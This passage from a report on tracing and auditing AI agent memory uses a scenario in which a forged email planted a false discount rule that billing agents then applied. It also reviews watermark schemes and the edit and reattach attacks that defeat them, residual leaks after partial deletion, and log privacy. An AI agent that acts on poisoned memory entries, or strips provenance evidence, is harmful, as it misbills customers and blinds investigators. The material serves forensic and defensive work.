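Someone with the key can later repeat each choice and check whether it matches the store. Each choice carries little information, with an average uncertainty of 1.14 to 1.26 bits depending on the kind of choice, so a 40-bit message needs more than thirty choices. To identify the writer of a single entry, MemMark uses a signed header for each session that contains the agent, user and session IDs. A hash tree like the one in MemLineage's log links each entry's hash to that header.

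Zhang and colleagues recovered all 40 bits from an unaltered copy of the store without outside logs. They recovered none from a version with signed fields and no watermark, but that version contained no hidden message, so the comparison doesn't show that signed fields would fail to identify a writer. They report a recovery rate of 15% with a wrong key. Their results for attacked stores imply rates of 15%, 20% and 35% for the three models they used, so the reported figure is the most favourable of the three.

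The tests also covered nine ways of changing the stores. When an attack only deleted records, the surviving records still gave the full message, and the check reported that some were missing. Edits did more damage. At the highest strength tested, edits to the content cut average recovery to 47%. An attack that reattached parts of the memory elsewhere cut recovery to 35% with one model, which is no better than using a wrong key.

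The average F1 score, which measures how well an agent's answers match the correct ones, fell only slightly, from 0.2816 to 0.2804. That average combines a gain on one memory system, A-MEM, with a loss of about 5% on the other, Graphiti. In a separate check with one model, searches on A-MEM found 53% of the relevant evidence, down from 60%.

The tests used two memory systems and ten long conversations, and Zhang and colleagues say the tests didn't cover every way an informed attacker might remove the evidence. The checks also need the data stored inside the records, which an intruder who copied only the sentences would leave behind. At the dental firm, MemMark could expose the changed writer on entry 81 but couldn't identify the forged email or the five instances that received the rule.

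### Deleting the rule and its summaries

Once the head of accounts has found the false rule, she might simply delete entry 81 and leave the digest in place.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much survives this kind of partial deletion. They planted random codes in 50 conversation histories between a user and an assistant. The assistant's memory held both the original text and summaries of the key facts. They then deleted the codes in different ways and tried to get the assistant to reveal them.

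Deleting only the original text did not measurably reduce the share of codes that leaked through the summaries. That share was 21% with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 21% and 20% with no deletion. When the researchers also rewrote the summaries from cleaned text, removed them, or replaced the code with a redaction mark, the assistant revealed no codes.

Summaries helped privacy somewhat because summarising drops many details, but it also creates a second copy of the details it keeps. With only the original text in memory and nothing deleted, the assistants revealed 79% and 70% of the codes.

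The study is small, and Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies of a random code. A false billing rule can survive as a paraphrase, such as "transfer customers pay four fifths of the price", and the firm would need the parent links to find it. The count also left out copies in caches and embeddings.

Deleting the entries can also destroy evidence, so the firm should first block agents from reading them, then copy them and their records to a place only investigators can open. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage when it took the compromised repository offline on 5 July.

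### Storage and privacy

Keeping these records takes little space at a firm of this size. If each of the twelve instances handles thirty sessions a day and reads ten entries in each, the read log gains 3,600 lines a day. At 200 bytes a line, that is 180 megabytes over a year of 250 working days. Saving the full context of every session takes more, perhaps 200 kilobytes each, or 18 gigabytes a year. That is still cheap to store, but reading such records can cost far more, as METR's bill shows.

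Privacy is the more serious objection. Even staff who aren't allowed to open the notes can see from a read log who has been asking about Harlow's debts. Saved contexts are worse because they contain the text of every restricted entry an agent read. Anyone who can open them can bypass all the firm's read rules.

The firm can reduce this risk by keeping two kinds of log. The everyday log would contain IDs, versions and times, and most investigations could start there. The other would contain the saved contexts, require a separate key to read, and expire sooner. When a clinic asks the firm to delete its data, the firm also has to delete the copies in the saved contexts.

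If a system deletes session contexts after ninety days but keeps memories for years, an investigator may find an old false rule but no record of the session in which it was written. The system should keep the fields that identify a memory's writer and source for at least as long as it keeps the memory and everything derived from it.

Detailed logs can also contain things a company doesn't want outsiders to publish. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

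### From the writer to the cause

The dental firm's records show that billing-2 read the digest and then sent invoices with a discount, but they don't prove that it gave the discount because of the digest. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes what influenced an agent from what justified its decision, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. A read log shows only that an entry was available to the agent, not that the entry influenced or justified its decision.

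METR had to judge influence from the transcripts. It counted a read only if the agent had responded to the message in some substantial way, and had a model score from 1 to 5 how much the agent then changed what it was doing. To show which kinds of message mattered most, it squared the scores, which gave larger changes more weight. This measures influence better than counting every retrieval equally, but the scores are still a model's estimates.

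The firm could get stronger evidence by rerunning billing-2's session twenty times with the digest in the context and twenty times without it, using the same model and instructions and with the tools disconnected. If billing-2 gave the discount in eighteen of the runs with the digest and none of the runs without it, the digest very probably caused the discount. The firm would need the saved context, the configuration version and a model that still runs. METR couldn't have run this test on the main model in the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and restricted access to it.

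Even then, the false rule would have three causes. Somebody forged an email, version 8 of the instructions told billing-3 to save pricing rules, and no one checked the rule before other agents could read it. Changing any one of these might have prevented the wrong invoices. The records help the firm find all three, but people have to decide who was at fault and what to change first.

The records may not be enough to establish who wrote the email. If it had come from the head of accounts' real address, they would lead to the same message, session and seven invoices, but somebody would still have to ask her whether she wrote it.
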